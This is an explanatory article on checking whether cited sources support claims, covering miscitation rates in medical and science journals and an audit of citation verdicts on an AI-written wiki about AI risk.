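# Checking whether cited sources support the claims made in AI safety and forecasting arguments

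## What it means for a source to support a claim

Writing about AI risk and the pace of AI progress relies heavily on citations. An author will usually cite a survey to show that most experts expect some capability by a certain year, and an experiment or a company document to show that an AI model deceived its testers. Readers mostly trust these citations without checking them. Citation checking means opening the source, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. Medical researchers have audited their own literature this way since the 1980s, largely by hand. Software that attempts this is only a few years old.

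Each check covers one claim-source pair, which is one statement and one source that the author cites for it. A statement with three references makes three pairs, because some of the references may support it while others do not. A source supports a claim when the claim appears in it, or follows from evidence in it, with the same scope, strength and conditions. A survey of people who published at machine-learning conferences does not support a claim about "scientists", which is a broader group. A finding that something may happen does not support a claim that it will. A forecast that assumes no new regulation does not support the same forecast without that assumption.

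### Bibliographic errors, fabricated references and miscitations

People often confuse three kinds of citation failure. A bibliographic error is a mistake in the author, title, year or identifier of a real source. A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. A miscitation cites a real source, often with correct bibliographic details, for a claim that the source does not support. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) explain in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* that "quotation errors", the term for miscitations in medical studies, covers paraphrases as well as word-for-word quotations.

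Fabricated references are punished most harshly, because language models produce them and nobody can defend them. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit papers with invented references to arXiv, the main server for early versions of physics and computer science papers, risk a year's suspension. But *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the literature on computing education, found that most suspicious references were mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary irregularities, though it also identified 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

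Studies define these categories differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts a wrong year or venue as a "hallucination", a term other studies reserve for works that never existed. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes details with no traceable origin from details that belong to another real paper. A page number with no traceable origin suggests that the model made it up, while one that belongs to another paper suggests that the model retrieved the wrong record. Anyone comparing two counts of "hallucinated references" has to look up what each study counted.

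A real reference is still a miscitation if the paper does not support the claim, so checking that a paper exists and checking that it supports the claim can give very different results. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, checked both. For most of the models, the cited papers almost always existed. However, 11 to 16 percent of the real references, depending on which model did the judging, did not support the claim they were cited for. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, note that a clerical error can also cause a miscitation, because misnumbering a reference list attaches the wrong paper to a sentence.

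### A test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage *P* from a source supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary reader would, with some chosen level of confidence, agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

Readers can check a claim against its source only if the claim makes sense by itself. They can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing from the context that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The claim also needs a date, because "The best AI model scores 40 percent on this exam" may be true in March and wrong by September, even if it cites the same source.

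A source can support a claim that the reader has to infer from it. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The reader has to add the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Most people would accept this inference, but a checker who only looked for matching words would miss it, because the number 558 does not appear in the passage.

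A checker must also decide which part of a sentence the source has to support. Zhang and Abernethy discuss a sentence about rock layers in East Greenland, East Svalbard and South China, with a citation mark directly after "South China". The cited paper concerns only South China, and the human label was "fully substantiated" because the author cited the paper for that location alone. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, checked the paper against all three places and rated the sentence lower. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. By default, the source has to support the clause or clauses just before the citation mark. It has to support earlier text only where the clause would otherwise lose its scope or subject.

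### Four questions about a claim and its source

Support in this sense is a narrow matter, and a reader usually wants to know more. Four questions arise about any claim-source pair, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Is the claim in the source?
2. Is the source strong evidence for the claim?
3. Is the source trustworthy?
4. Is the claim true?

Suppose an author writes that a one-day course makes people better at forecasting, and cites a single study. If the study found only that people felt more confident after the course, it does not support the claim, and the author has miscited it.

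Suppose instead that the source is a blog post in which the instructor states that the course improved the students' forecasts. The post contains the claim, but the evidence is one teacher's impression of one class. A randomized trial with 2,000 participants and a large effect would be strong evidence on paper, but nobody should trust the result if the company that sells the course ran the trial, refuses to share the data and quietly dropped the participants who did badly. If an independent university team ran the trial, announced its analysis plan in advance and published everything, the source would be highly trustworthy, but the claim could still be false. The team might have drawn an unusual sample by chance, and five larger trials might have found no effect.

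A true claim can also carry a citation that does not support it. Finding a miscitation therefore does not refute the claim, though it removes one reason for believing it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately test only whether the source supports the claim, and leave source quality and truth to other methods. Starting with this question is also practical, because a checker needs only the two texts and some care to see whether a claim is in a source, while judging the strength of the evidence takes knowledge of the field.

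The "empty citation", a common practice, falls between the first two questions. The cited work contains the claim, but only because it cites another work for it, usually when a review article repeats a figure from an older trial. Such a citation passes the test of support, but the source adds no evidence of its own. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, report that many researchers still count these citations as errors. The reference doesn't take readers to the original finding, and it credits the wrong people. An audit's reported error rate depends partly on whether it counts empty citations.

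### Verdicts and their severity

Auditors give each claim-source pair one of a few verdicts. The names vary, but five verdicts cover most cases: supported, partly supported, unsupported, contradicted, and cannot be checked.

A claim is partly supported when its core is in the source but some detail or qualification is wrong or missing. Zhang and Abernethy cite an anatomy paper which states that the right kidney artery branches off higher than the left in 65 percent of cases, while its source gives 53.3 percent. In another of their examples, a sentence about pressure in cooling magma omits a condition that the source treats as significant, the presence of a particular mineral. A claim is unsupported when it is absent from the source. For example, the same dataset includes a sentence about how students behave in translation classes that cites a paper on protein expression.

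A source contradicts a claim when it supports the opposite conclusion. Wakeling and colleagues describe a commentary on a scale for judging the quality of medical studies, which later reviews cited in favor of using the scale although the commentary pointed to the opposite conclusion. Some schemes count such cases as "unsupported". A separate category is useful because a source that contradicts a claim is evidence against it, while a source on another subject is not evidence either way.

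The last verdict applies when reading the source cannot settle whether it supports the claim. In Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’*, Aaron Cumberledge, who audited general science journals with Neal Smith, discusses papers that cite an earlier work for their method. He explains that one crucial step might have changed, and the auditors had no way to tell. They labeled these citations "impossible to substantiate". A checker faces a similar problem when a source is behind a paywall or its page has vanished.

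Many audits also grade errors by severity. A major error means that the source contradicts the claim or fails to support it, while a minor error changes a detail but not the point. Baethge and Jergas illustrate both with examples from the 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues that began this line of research. The major error was in a paper that said immediate memory stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. The minor error was in a paper that referred to "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

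The line between major and minor errors is less firm than these examples suggest. He and colleagues count inaccurately reported values as major errors, while the medical studies use a slightly wrong rate as a standard example of a minor one. *SemanticCite* (2025), a tool for checking citations, has a separate class for unclear cases. Its example is a claim that vitamin D prevents *all* cases of osteoporosis, cited to a source that describes varying effectiveness. Most readers would call that a clear overstatement.

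Even so, trained people who apply the same written definitions agree fairly well. Researchers measure this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 0.73 across the seven studies that reported it, and the annotators who worked with He and colleagues reached about 0.75. This agreement is good but not perfect, so some of any checker's "mistakes" will be cases on which careful people differ.

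Severity describes the mismatch between a claim and its source, not the effect on the argument. A major error in a background remark may not affect the argument at all, while a minor error can do real damage in a load-bearing citation, meaning one whose failure would weaken the conclusion. For example, if an argument needs a probability above 50 percent, the difference between 48 and 53 percent in the source matters a great deal.

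### Misses and false alarms

A checker is a person or program that judges whether a source supports a claim. It can fail in two directions. A miss is an unsupported citation that the checker passes, and a false alarm is a sound citation that it flags. Suppose a text contains 100 claim-source pairs, of which 15 are unsupported, and a checker flags 20:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
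| Unsupported citation (15) | 12 correct flags | 3 misses |
| Sound citation (85) | 8 false alarms | 77 correct passes |

Suppose 15 of 100 citations are errors, and a checker flags 20 citations, 12 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 12 of 20, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of errors it flags, is 12 of 15, or 80 percent. Both measures are needed because a checker that flags all 100 citations has perfect recall but a precision of only 15 percent, while one that flags nothing raises no false alarms but misses every error. A credulous checker tends to miss errors because it passes too much, and a dismissive one flags too many citations.

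Making a checker stricter tends to reduce missed errors but increase false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) planted errors in the citations of court opinions and legal briefs. The hardest errors to catch changed only the page number, so the citation still named the right case. Telling language models to check the cited page raised recall on these errors by 10 to 28 percentage points in the court opinions, but it also produced more false alarms.

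*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer review, includes a close reading of 150 mistakes that AI checkers made on supported claims. In one type, the checker found the right passage and recognized the substance of the claim, but downgraded it to "partially supported" because the passage did not repeat an exact count or numerical threshold word for word.

### Why texts on AI risk are hard to check

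Most of these definitions come from medicine and the natural sciences, where a typical source is a journal article with a fixed text. They are harder to apply to texts on AI risk and forecasting, where many central claims are forecasts. Nobody can establish in 2026 whether a forecast for 2035 is true, but a checker can still ask whether the source gives the forecast with the same date, probability and conditions, and how much weight the forecaster's method or record deserves.

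The sources are also more mixed. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, contains journal articles and conference papers, but also many preprints, think-tank reports, product pages, and "system cards" in which companies describe tests of their own models. Elsewhere authors cite forum posts and opinion surveys. When a developer's own page is the source for what its product can do, the page may well contain the claim word for word, but that doesn't show whether the page can be trusted.

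Web pages also change. *SemLink* (2026) describes semantic drift, in which a link still works but the page now has different content, a problem that is harder to notice than a dead link. Earlier studies summarized in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) found that about a fifth of web links in scholarly papers no longer worked, and that over three quarters of web references led to content that had changed since the citation.

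Whether a company's safety policy supports a claim can depend on which version is cited. OpenAI rewrote its framework for dangerous capabilities in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. One version of the framework could therefore support a sentence about how OpenAI classifies that risk, while the next contradicts it. Such changes are frequent enough that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks them on a public dashboard, described in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

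Finally, a single claim may need several sources. "AI progress has outrun the forecasts" needs one source for the forecasts and another for what happened. Neither source supports the sentence when checked separately, although together they might. The opposite problem arises when an author cites one source for a compound claim. An automated check of Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a page on the conduct of AI companies, examined a claim that organizations fill in questionnaires on seven areas of AI safety and governance, and that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes all the answers on its transparency platform. The cited source was an index that rates seven AI companies across six domains and doesn't mention the OECD platform. The checker, a small Anthropic model, returned "contradicted" with 50 percent confidence. "Unsupported" would probably have been more accurate, since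 an index with six domains does not conflict with a questionnaire on seven areas. The claim may even accurately describe some other scheme but cite the wrong source.

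## How often academic papers misstate the sources they cite

Researchers who audit samples of journal citations by hand find that, on average, about one citation in six contains an error, and about one in twelve has no real support in its source. Most of these audits cover medicine. Error rates in individual studies range from about 7 to 83 percent, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers counted errors.

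### Medicine

The largest summary is Baethge and Jergas's 2025 meta-analysis in *Research Integrity and Peer Review*. It pools the results of 46 studies from 14 countries and 22 medical fields, covering about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. A "quotation" here is a claim paired with the source it cites.

Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Major errors made up 8.0 percent of all quotations (6.4 to 10.0) and minor errors 7.8 percent. Empty (second-hand) citations made up 5.3 percent. These parts do not add up to the total because not every study reported every category.

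The confidence interval describes the average over all studies, but the results of individual studies vary much more widely. Baethge and Jergas also give a prediction interval of 5 to 46 percent, the range in which they would expect the result of one new study to fall. An audit of a few medical journals that found an error rate of 8 percent, or of 35 percent, would therefore not be unusual.

Baethge and Jergas found no sign that error rates had improved over the years the quotations came from. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (about −0.25).

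Many of the errors matter to the papers that contain them. In an earlier audit of quotations of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated how important each wrong quotation was to the citing paper's message. Of the wrong quotations, 21 percent were highly important, 74 percent were of intermediate importance and 5 percent were of negligible importance. If those shares held across medicine, three or four of every 100 citations would be wrong and highly important to the citing paper's message.

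### Errors per reference and errors per statement

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers pooled 28 studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) and estimated a total error rate of 25.4 percent, with major errors at 11.9 percent. Their later total is about a third lower because they changed their method, not because medical authors cut their errors by that much. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the 28 old studies, the total was 17.0 percent, almost the same as for the full set of 46.

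The denominator changed. Most auditors had picked entries from a paper's reference list, checked the statements that cite them, and divided the number of errors by the number of references. But a paper often cites the same reference more than once. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) found four studies that had counted both references and quotations (statements that cite a reference), and these averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. In one extreme case, a single reference had 13.

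Mogull then recalculated the results of 15 studies. They had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241, which earlier authors had often reported as a percentage. Those references corresponded to an estimated 5,535 quotations, which gives an error rate of 14.5 percent. The second figure is the relevant one for estimating how often a source fails to support the sentence citing it.

This correction may go too far. Ten of the 15 studies had not recorded how many statements they covered, so Mogull estimated the number. Those studies also reported only one result per reference, however often the paper cited it. If a paper cites a source twice and gets it wrong both times, the calculation counts one error in two quotations instead of two. Mogull expected the method to overstate the error rate, because four of the ten studies had recorded the most serious error they found for each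 reference. But in the 2025 data, the error rate was 12.7 percent in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations and 21.5 percent in the 24 where they did not. They conclude that their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

Even specialists get this distinction wrong. Wakeling and colleagues credit Mogull with pointing out that some studies count the *articles* that contain at least one error, but Mogull's paper centers on the difference between quotations and references.

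The older figure is also still in use. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a news report from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, quotes researchers who wrote that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains errors. This is close to the 2015 result and defensible as a statement about references, but many readers will take it to mean that one in four cited claims is wrong, which the later work does not support.

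### Other fields

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25 percent of them. According to Times Higher Education, the citations came in equal numbers from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*.

The auditors found 12.9 percent of all citations "impossible to substantiate", which is about half of that 25 percent. Another 8.5 percent were unsubstantiated, and 3.6 percent had a minor error. So about 12 percent of citations had a demonstrable mismatch between claim and source. Times Higher Education called the whole quarter "wrong or misleading" in its headline, which is too strong for citations that nobody could check.

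*The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) addresses papers that mischaracterize earlier findings. Its labels are similar enough to Smith and Cumberledge's that Zhang and Abernethy could base one set of three labels on both studies: fully substantiated, partially substantiated and unsubstantiated.

Cumberledge and Smith also audited leading history journals in 2023, with Riley. Wakeling and colleagues include that audit in their review of 23 studies. Most of the studies cover medical fields, and 19 of them checked fewer than 400 citations each. The reported error rates range from 6.6 to 40 percent, with most between 15 and 20 percent.

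Wakeling and colleagues asked researchers whether their work had been cited appropriately. They collected citations from articles published by five open-access publishers between 2018 and 2020, removed self-citations, and emailed almost 128,000 cited authors. They asked each author about one paragraph that cited their work. Of the 2,648 who responded, 16.6 percent disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

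The miscitation rate ranged from 13.1 percent in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4 percent in engineering and technology, and was 18.6 percent in the social sciences and humanities. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence that miscitation is about as common in other fields as in medicine, though limited, because four out of five respondents worked in the health or life sciences and only 156 worked in the social sciences and humanities.

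The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. Only about 2 percent of the invited authors took part, probably because many email systems blocked the invitation or marked it as spam. Spam filtering doesn't depend on whether an author has been misquoted, so it need not have biased the result. But authors who resent how others cite them may have been more willing to answer.

### What counts as an error, and who decides

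The main results agree better on serious errors than on errors overall:

| Source | Material | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 studies in medicine | 25.4 per 100 references | 11.9 per 100 references |
| Mogull | 15 studies in medicine | 14.5% of quotations | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 studies in medicine | 16.9% of quotations | 8.0% |
| Smith and Cumberledge | 250 citations in general science journals | 25% of citations | 8.5% |
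| Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 authors, one citation each | 16.6% of citations | 8.1% |

For Wakeling and colleagues, the last column is the share of authors who said their article contradicted the statement or had nothing to do with it. All four rates per citation or quotation lie between 8 and 9.5 percent. The three medical reviews share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Rates of serious error also vary a lot between single studies, with the 2025 prediction interval running from 2 to 26 percent. Still, "about one in twelve" is better supported as an average for serious errors than any figure is for errors of all kinds.

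People checking citations agree less about minor errors. In the only study known to Jergas and Baethge that measured agreement on minor errors separately, kappa was 0.26, compared with an average of about 0.75 for errors overall. Two careful people who check the same citations will often disagree about which small inaccuracies to count as errors, so any total that includes them depends partly on who did the checking.

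In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, cited authors answered several questions about the same citations, and the error rate depends on which answers count as errors. It is 8.1 percent if only citations where the article contradicts the statement or is unrelated to it count, and 16.6 percent if the test is whether the cited author considers the citation appropriate. It rises to 37.6 percent if everything short of full support counts, because another 29.5 percent of authors said that their article only partially supported the statement. Of the authors who thought that a citation oversimplified their work, 43.7 percent still called it appropriate, and one commented that it was "good enough" although there was more nuance to the matter.

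Auditors of ecology and geography journals also have to decide whether to count doubtful citations as errors. Todd and colleagues reported in the title of their 2010 paper that one in four citations in marine biology is inappropriate. Wakeling and colleagues, describing the same study, put its total error rate at 13.6 percent, with empty citations making up more than half of the errors. Presumably the higher figure includes citations whose support was unclear and the lower one leaves them out.

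Who judges the citations also matters. Most auditors are specialists who wrote neither the citing paper nor the cited one. They know the field, but they can misread a source just as the citing author did. Cited authors know their own papers best, and they don't seem to be especially harsh judges, though they might be expected to object to any loss of nuance. Besides the survey, Wakeling and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Pavlovic and colleagues, who checked 7,438 citations of 27 well-known biomedical papers and consulted the cited paper's first author about suspected errors. They found an error rate of 9.2 percent, well below the average for medicine.

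The choice of journals can nearly double the error rate an audit finds. Mogull compares two audits of orthopedic journals that used very similar methods. One, covering 2007 and 2008, found an error rate of 38 percent, and the other, covering 2009, found 20 percent. But the audits found similar rates in the two journals they both sampled: 22.8 and 20.0 percent for one journal, and 15.8 and 16.2 percent for the other. Most of the overall difference seems to come from the journals that only one team sampled. A single audit therefore can't show that one field cites more carefully than another.

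### How one of these figures was retold

In a 2025 speech accepting an award for health communication, Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said that a recent study had shown that 17 percent of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the findings of the cited paper. Schneider (2025) reproduces part of the speech in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*.

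Two studies from that summer could be the source of the 17 percent figure, since 16.6 and 16.9 both round to 17. Schneider's links show that it was the survey by Wakeling and colleagues. The words "recent study" link to that survey, and the 17 percent links to a news item in *Science* by Jeffrey Brainard. The news item almost certainly drew on the survey too. Schneider, who studies quotation errors, adds that the other study, a meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, was not yet out when Brainard's piece appeared.

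Thorp correctly uses citations as the unit, as the survey did. "The general literature" is also fair, though most respondents were health and life scientists. The phrase would have been a clear overstatement if the source had been the meta-analysis, which covers only medicine. Thorp's verb is the weak point, because respondents disagreed that a citation was *appropriate*, and an author can do so because the citing paper should have credited someone else. When Wakeling and colleagues asked directly whether the citation was misleading for the reader, 12.7 percent agreed.

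The survey found that one in six *citations* mischaracterizes the work cited, but the headline of the *Science* item applied that figure to *papers*. This understates the problem, because a paper usually has many citations. Wakeling and colleagues give 34 references as the average for a social science article. If each of 34 citations had an independent one-in-six chance of being wrong, the chance that a paper contained at least one error would be 1 − (5/6)³⁴, or 99.8 percent. Real errors probably cluster in careless papers, which lowers that figure, but the share of papers with at least one error must still be far above one in six.

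### Writing outside journals

Nearly all of these rates describe peer-reviewed journal articles. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of quotations on the web and in advertisements. They note that the studies they included rarely examined reviews, editorials or grey literature (reports and similar documents that appear outside journals).

Some limited evidence comes from the briefs that the American Psychological Association submits to courts to inform judges about research. Over 25 percent of the citations in these briefs misrepresented the research, according to a machine-written summary of *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science*, a commentary on a 2025 article by Marcus and colleagues. That is higher than most journal rates, but an advocate's brief is an unusual kind of text, and the definition of an error may also differ.

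Applying the 17 percent figure to blog posts, forum essays or think-tank reports would therefore be a guess, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Blog posts don't need a reviewer's approval, but reviewers seldom check citations anyway, and links make sources easier for readers to check. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education about tracing one claim to an old edition of a 1,000-page medical textbook, with no page number to guide the search.

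Some of the findings are still useful outside journals. Citations in respectable outlets need checking too, because the most prestigious science journals also had plenty of errors. Citations are most reliable when they report what the source is mainly about. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, authors accepted 83.2 percent of citations to a central element of their article, but only 52.8 percent of those to a minor element and 38.7 percent of those to background material.

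The average error rate is also a poor guide to any particular source. Several researchers have checked how others cite a single publication. Wakeling and colleagues list error rates of 7.8 percent for a guideline on brain-imaging studies, 13 percent for a book about the *Challenger* launch decision, 26 percent for an influential paper on active learning, and 98 percent for indirect quotations of the commentary that reviewers cited in favor of a rating scale it criticized. Jergas and Baethge excluded such studies from their average because people tend to audit a paper when they already suspect that others misquote it. But an argument that rests on one famous survey or forecast is more like these cases than like a random sample of citations, and the error rate for citations of that source could be anywhere in this range.

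The figures also predate the wide use of language models, since the newest quotations in the meta-analysis date from 2022. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI. They expect that uncritical use of AI in writing could add errors, and that AI could also help find them.

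## How often it happens in writing on AI risk and technology forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an audit in which people checked a random sample of citations in texts on AI risk or forecasting. The closest substitutes are a language model's check of whether sources supported the claims in one wiki on AI risk, and a human review of the sources behind estimates of data center energy use. The human reviewers checked only whether a reader could find each source, not whether it supported the claim.

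### A wiki that a language model wrote and checked

Longterm Wiki, part of an experimental project by a small nonprofit, covers AI risk and the people and organizations that work on it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes all of its pages, so the wiki's error rates describe machine-written text. People who write forum essays or think-tank reports may do better or worse. Some percentages on the wiki's pages have no footnote and may be Claude's own guesses, which a citation check can't catch.

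In June 2026 the wiki's public citation dashboard gave results for 3,490 citations. For each one, a language model had compared the claim with the cited page:

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |

The dashboard's headline was "83% accurate". That figure adds the first two rows, so it includes 918 citations with minor issues. Only 57 percent of citations got the verdict "accurate". The dashboard flagged 15 percent, the 518 citations rated inaccurate or unsupported.

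Leaving minor issues out of the error count is defensible, since journal auditors also report major errors separately. But the wiki's 15 percent then has to be compared with the 8 percent of quotations in medical journals that contain a major error, not the 17 percent that contain any error. Counting minor issues raises the wiki's rate to 41 percent, so it is about twice the medical average either way.

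Part of that gap may arise because journal auditors judge one statement at a time, while the wiki's checker gives one verdict for each footnoted passage, which can contain several statements. If a passage makes five statements and each has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the passage is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

### The 98 percent accuracy rate

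A separate dashboard on the same site, Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, covers footnotes and also database entries, such as an organization's revenue or a person's employer. In May 2026 it listed 10,239 records: 7,562 verified as correct, 1,363 with issues and 1,314 that the software could not verify. The page listed 74 percent of the records as verified and also gave an "accuracy rate" of 98 percent.

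The 74 percent is the 7,562 confirmed records divided by all 10,239 records. The page's accuracy rate is 97.8 percent because it divides the confirmed records by only the sum of those records, the 141 contradicted ones and the 28 outdated ones. This leaves out 1,314 records that the software could not verify and 1,194 with lesser issues, which together are about a quarter of the total. If the lesser issues also counted as errors, and only the unverifiable records were left out, the rate would be 85 percent.

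The accuracy rate can also rise while the number of verified records falls. An earlier copy of the dashboard showed 12,302 records, of which 8,618 were verified and 384 contradicted, and the accuracy rate was 95 percent. By May, Longterm Wiki had about 1,000 fewer verified records, but the rate had risen three points because most of the contradicted records had disappeared. The page labels contradicted records "Fix now", so its maintainers presumably corrected or deleted many of them. The dashboard therefore describes the site after some repairs, so the error rate in Claude's first drafts was probably higher than the dashboard shows.

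Some of the bad verdicts have little to do with sources. The May copy shows 50 records about who worked where, five of which are marked as contradicted. Four of those five have a code such as "27NtK5myAG" in place of the person's name, which looks like a database fault. The checker also marked the record linking Holden Karnofsky to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as unverifiable with 95 percent confidence. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, so the problem is probably the page the checker used.

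### Whether the verdicts are right

There seems to be no published comparison of the wiki's verdicts with human judgments. The site shows a confidence level next to each verdict, but there is no sign that anyone has tested whether verdicts with 85 percent confidence are right 85 percent of the time. The wiki's makers are also less likely to run such a test now. In June 2026 QURI, the nonprofit behind the wiki, announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it was ending new research and software development and would have no full-time staff. The wiki is not among the three tools the announcement lists as ones QURI will keep running.

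The individual checks are public, though, and two of them show why the totals are hard to interpret. In one, Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, listed five objections to a passage in Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines* on when Anthropic expects powerful AI. One objection was that the passage puts the title of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in double quotation marks where the source has single ones. Another was that the passage names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy where the source has "OSTP", the same office.

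A third objection was serious. In the passage, Amodei predicts at Davos that AI will surpass almost all humans at almost all tasks within two or three years, but according to Haiku, neither Davos nor that time frame appears in the source. Haiku gave the whole passage a single verdict of "partial". A human auditor would have ignored the quotation marks and might well have marked the Davos prediction as a major error.

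The other check, of a footnote in Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content*, was too lenient. The wiki gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as about 3 percent, based on "recent benchmarks". According to Haiku's output, the source contains only OpenAI's claim on this point, which is that GPT-4 is 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to give factual responses. The verdict was again "partial", presumably because the rest of the passage, on the range of rates for chatbots in general, does match the source. By the standards of the medical audits, a statistic missing from its source is a major error.

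"Partial" seems to correspond to "minor issues" on the citation dashboard. If so, the 918 citations rated "partial" include both trivial complaints and real failures. If a third of them were serious errors, the rate of serious errors would be 24 percent instead of 15. If half of the 518 flagged citations were false alarms and the checker had missed nothing, the rate would be 7 percent.

A short formula shows how the true rate depends on the quality of the checker. Let *p* be the true share of citations with a serious error, *r* the checker's recall, and *f* the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Setting this equal to the wiki's 14.8 percent and solving for *p* gives *p* = (0.148 − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). Nobody has measured *r* or *f* for this checker, but a few plausible values give very different answers:

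| Recall (*r*) | Sound citations wrongly flagged (*f*) | True rate of serious errors (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% | 13% |
| 60% | 2% | 22% |

The flagged 15 percent is consistent with a wiki that cites about as accurately as a typical medical journal, or with one whose error rate is almost three times as high. The true rate may be toward the higher end because Anthropic models both write and check the pages, and a checker could repeat the writer's misreading of a source.

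Machine-written text doesn't necessarily cite sources less accurately than human text. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes a test of WikiCrow, a system that writes encyclopedia articles with a language model. Human experts graded 375 statements from WikiCrow and the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. Of WikiCrow's statements, 13.5 percent had citations that didn't support them, compared with 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. The team that tested WikiCrow also built it, and the articles had nothing to do with AI risk. But the graders were human, and the error rate they found for machine-written text is close to the one on the wiki's dashboard.

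### Sources behind data center energy estimates

Technology forecasts haven't had even an automated check on this scale. The nearest thing to an audit is *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022). It covers 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 that made original calculations of regional or global data center electricity use, with 258 estimates in total.

Mytton and Ashtine then listed the key sources behind each publication's calculations and sorted them by use: servers, storage, networks, buildings and cooling, or market data such as sales figures. This produced 676 traces, each linking a publication to a source in one category. Only 31 percent of the sources were peer-reviewed publications, and 38 percent were reports, including some that authors had published themselves. Another 11 percent had broken web links when the reviewers tried them in February 2022, and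 10 percent were cited too vaguely to locate. About a fifth of the sources were therefore unavailable to readers, though the reviewers did not look further once a link failed, and some of the dead pages may survive in web archives.

Even a working link may not lead to the original data. Thirty percent of the publications used Cisco, a maker of network equipment, as a source, mostly for its figures on internet traffic. Cisco now redirects most of the old links to its latest release, so readers see different numbers from those the author used. IDC, a market research firm cited by 43 percent of the publications, supplies much of its data through private reports.

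A source that is easy to find may still not support the claim, so none of these percentages is a miscitation rate. A later audit would be limited, though, because a checker would have to mark many of these citations "cannot be checked".

Mytton and Ashtine also examined only the sources that the 46 publications cite directly. Their method would count a paper as an available source even if the paper took its numbers from a page that no longer exists. In one example from the review, a 2018 paper by Malmodin and Lundén cites a 2016 report by Shehabi and colleagues, which cites a 2014 paper by Van Heddeghem and colleagues. All three also use IDC's market data, so an error in IDC's figures could affect all of them, even though they look like separate estimates.

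The review itself contains what looks like a miscitation. Its introduction cites earlier research for the claim that data centers could, in some scenarios, reach 51 percent of global electricity demand by 2030. But the highest estimate for 2030 in the collection is 8,253 terawatt-hours (TWh), from a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler. If that were 51 percent of demand, the world would use about 16,000 TWh in 2030. Mytton's blog post *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* puts data centers at 196 to 400 TWh in 2020, or 1 to 2 percent of world demand, which implies that the world already used about 20,000 TWh that year. The post explains that Andrae and Edler estimated the much broader category of information technology, which includes data centers. The 51 percent almost certainly refers to that broader category.

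### Forecasts that people cite after the data disagree

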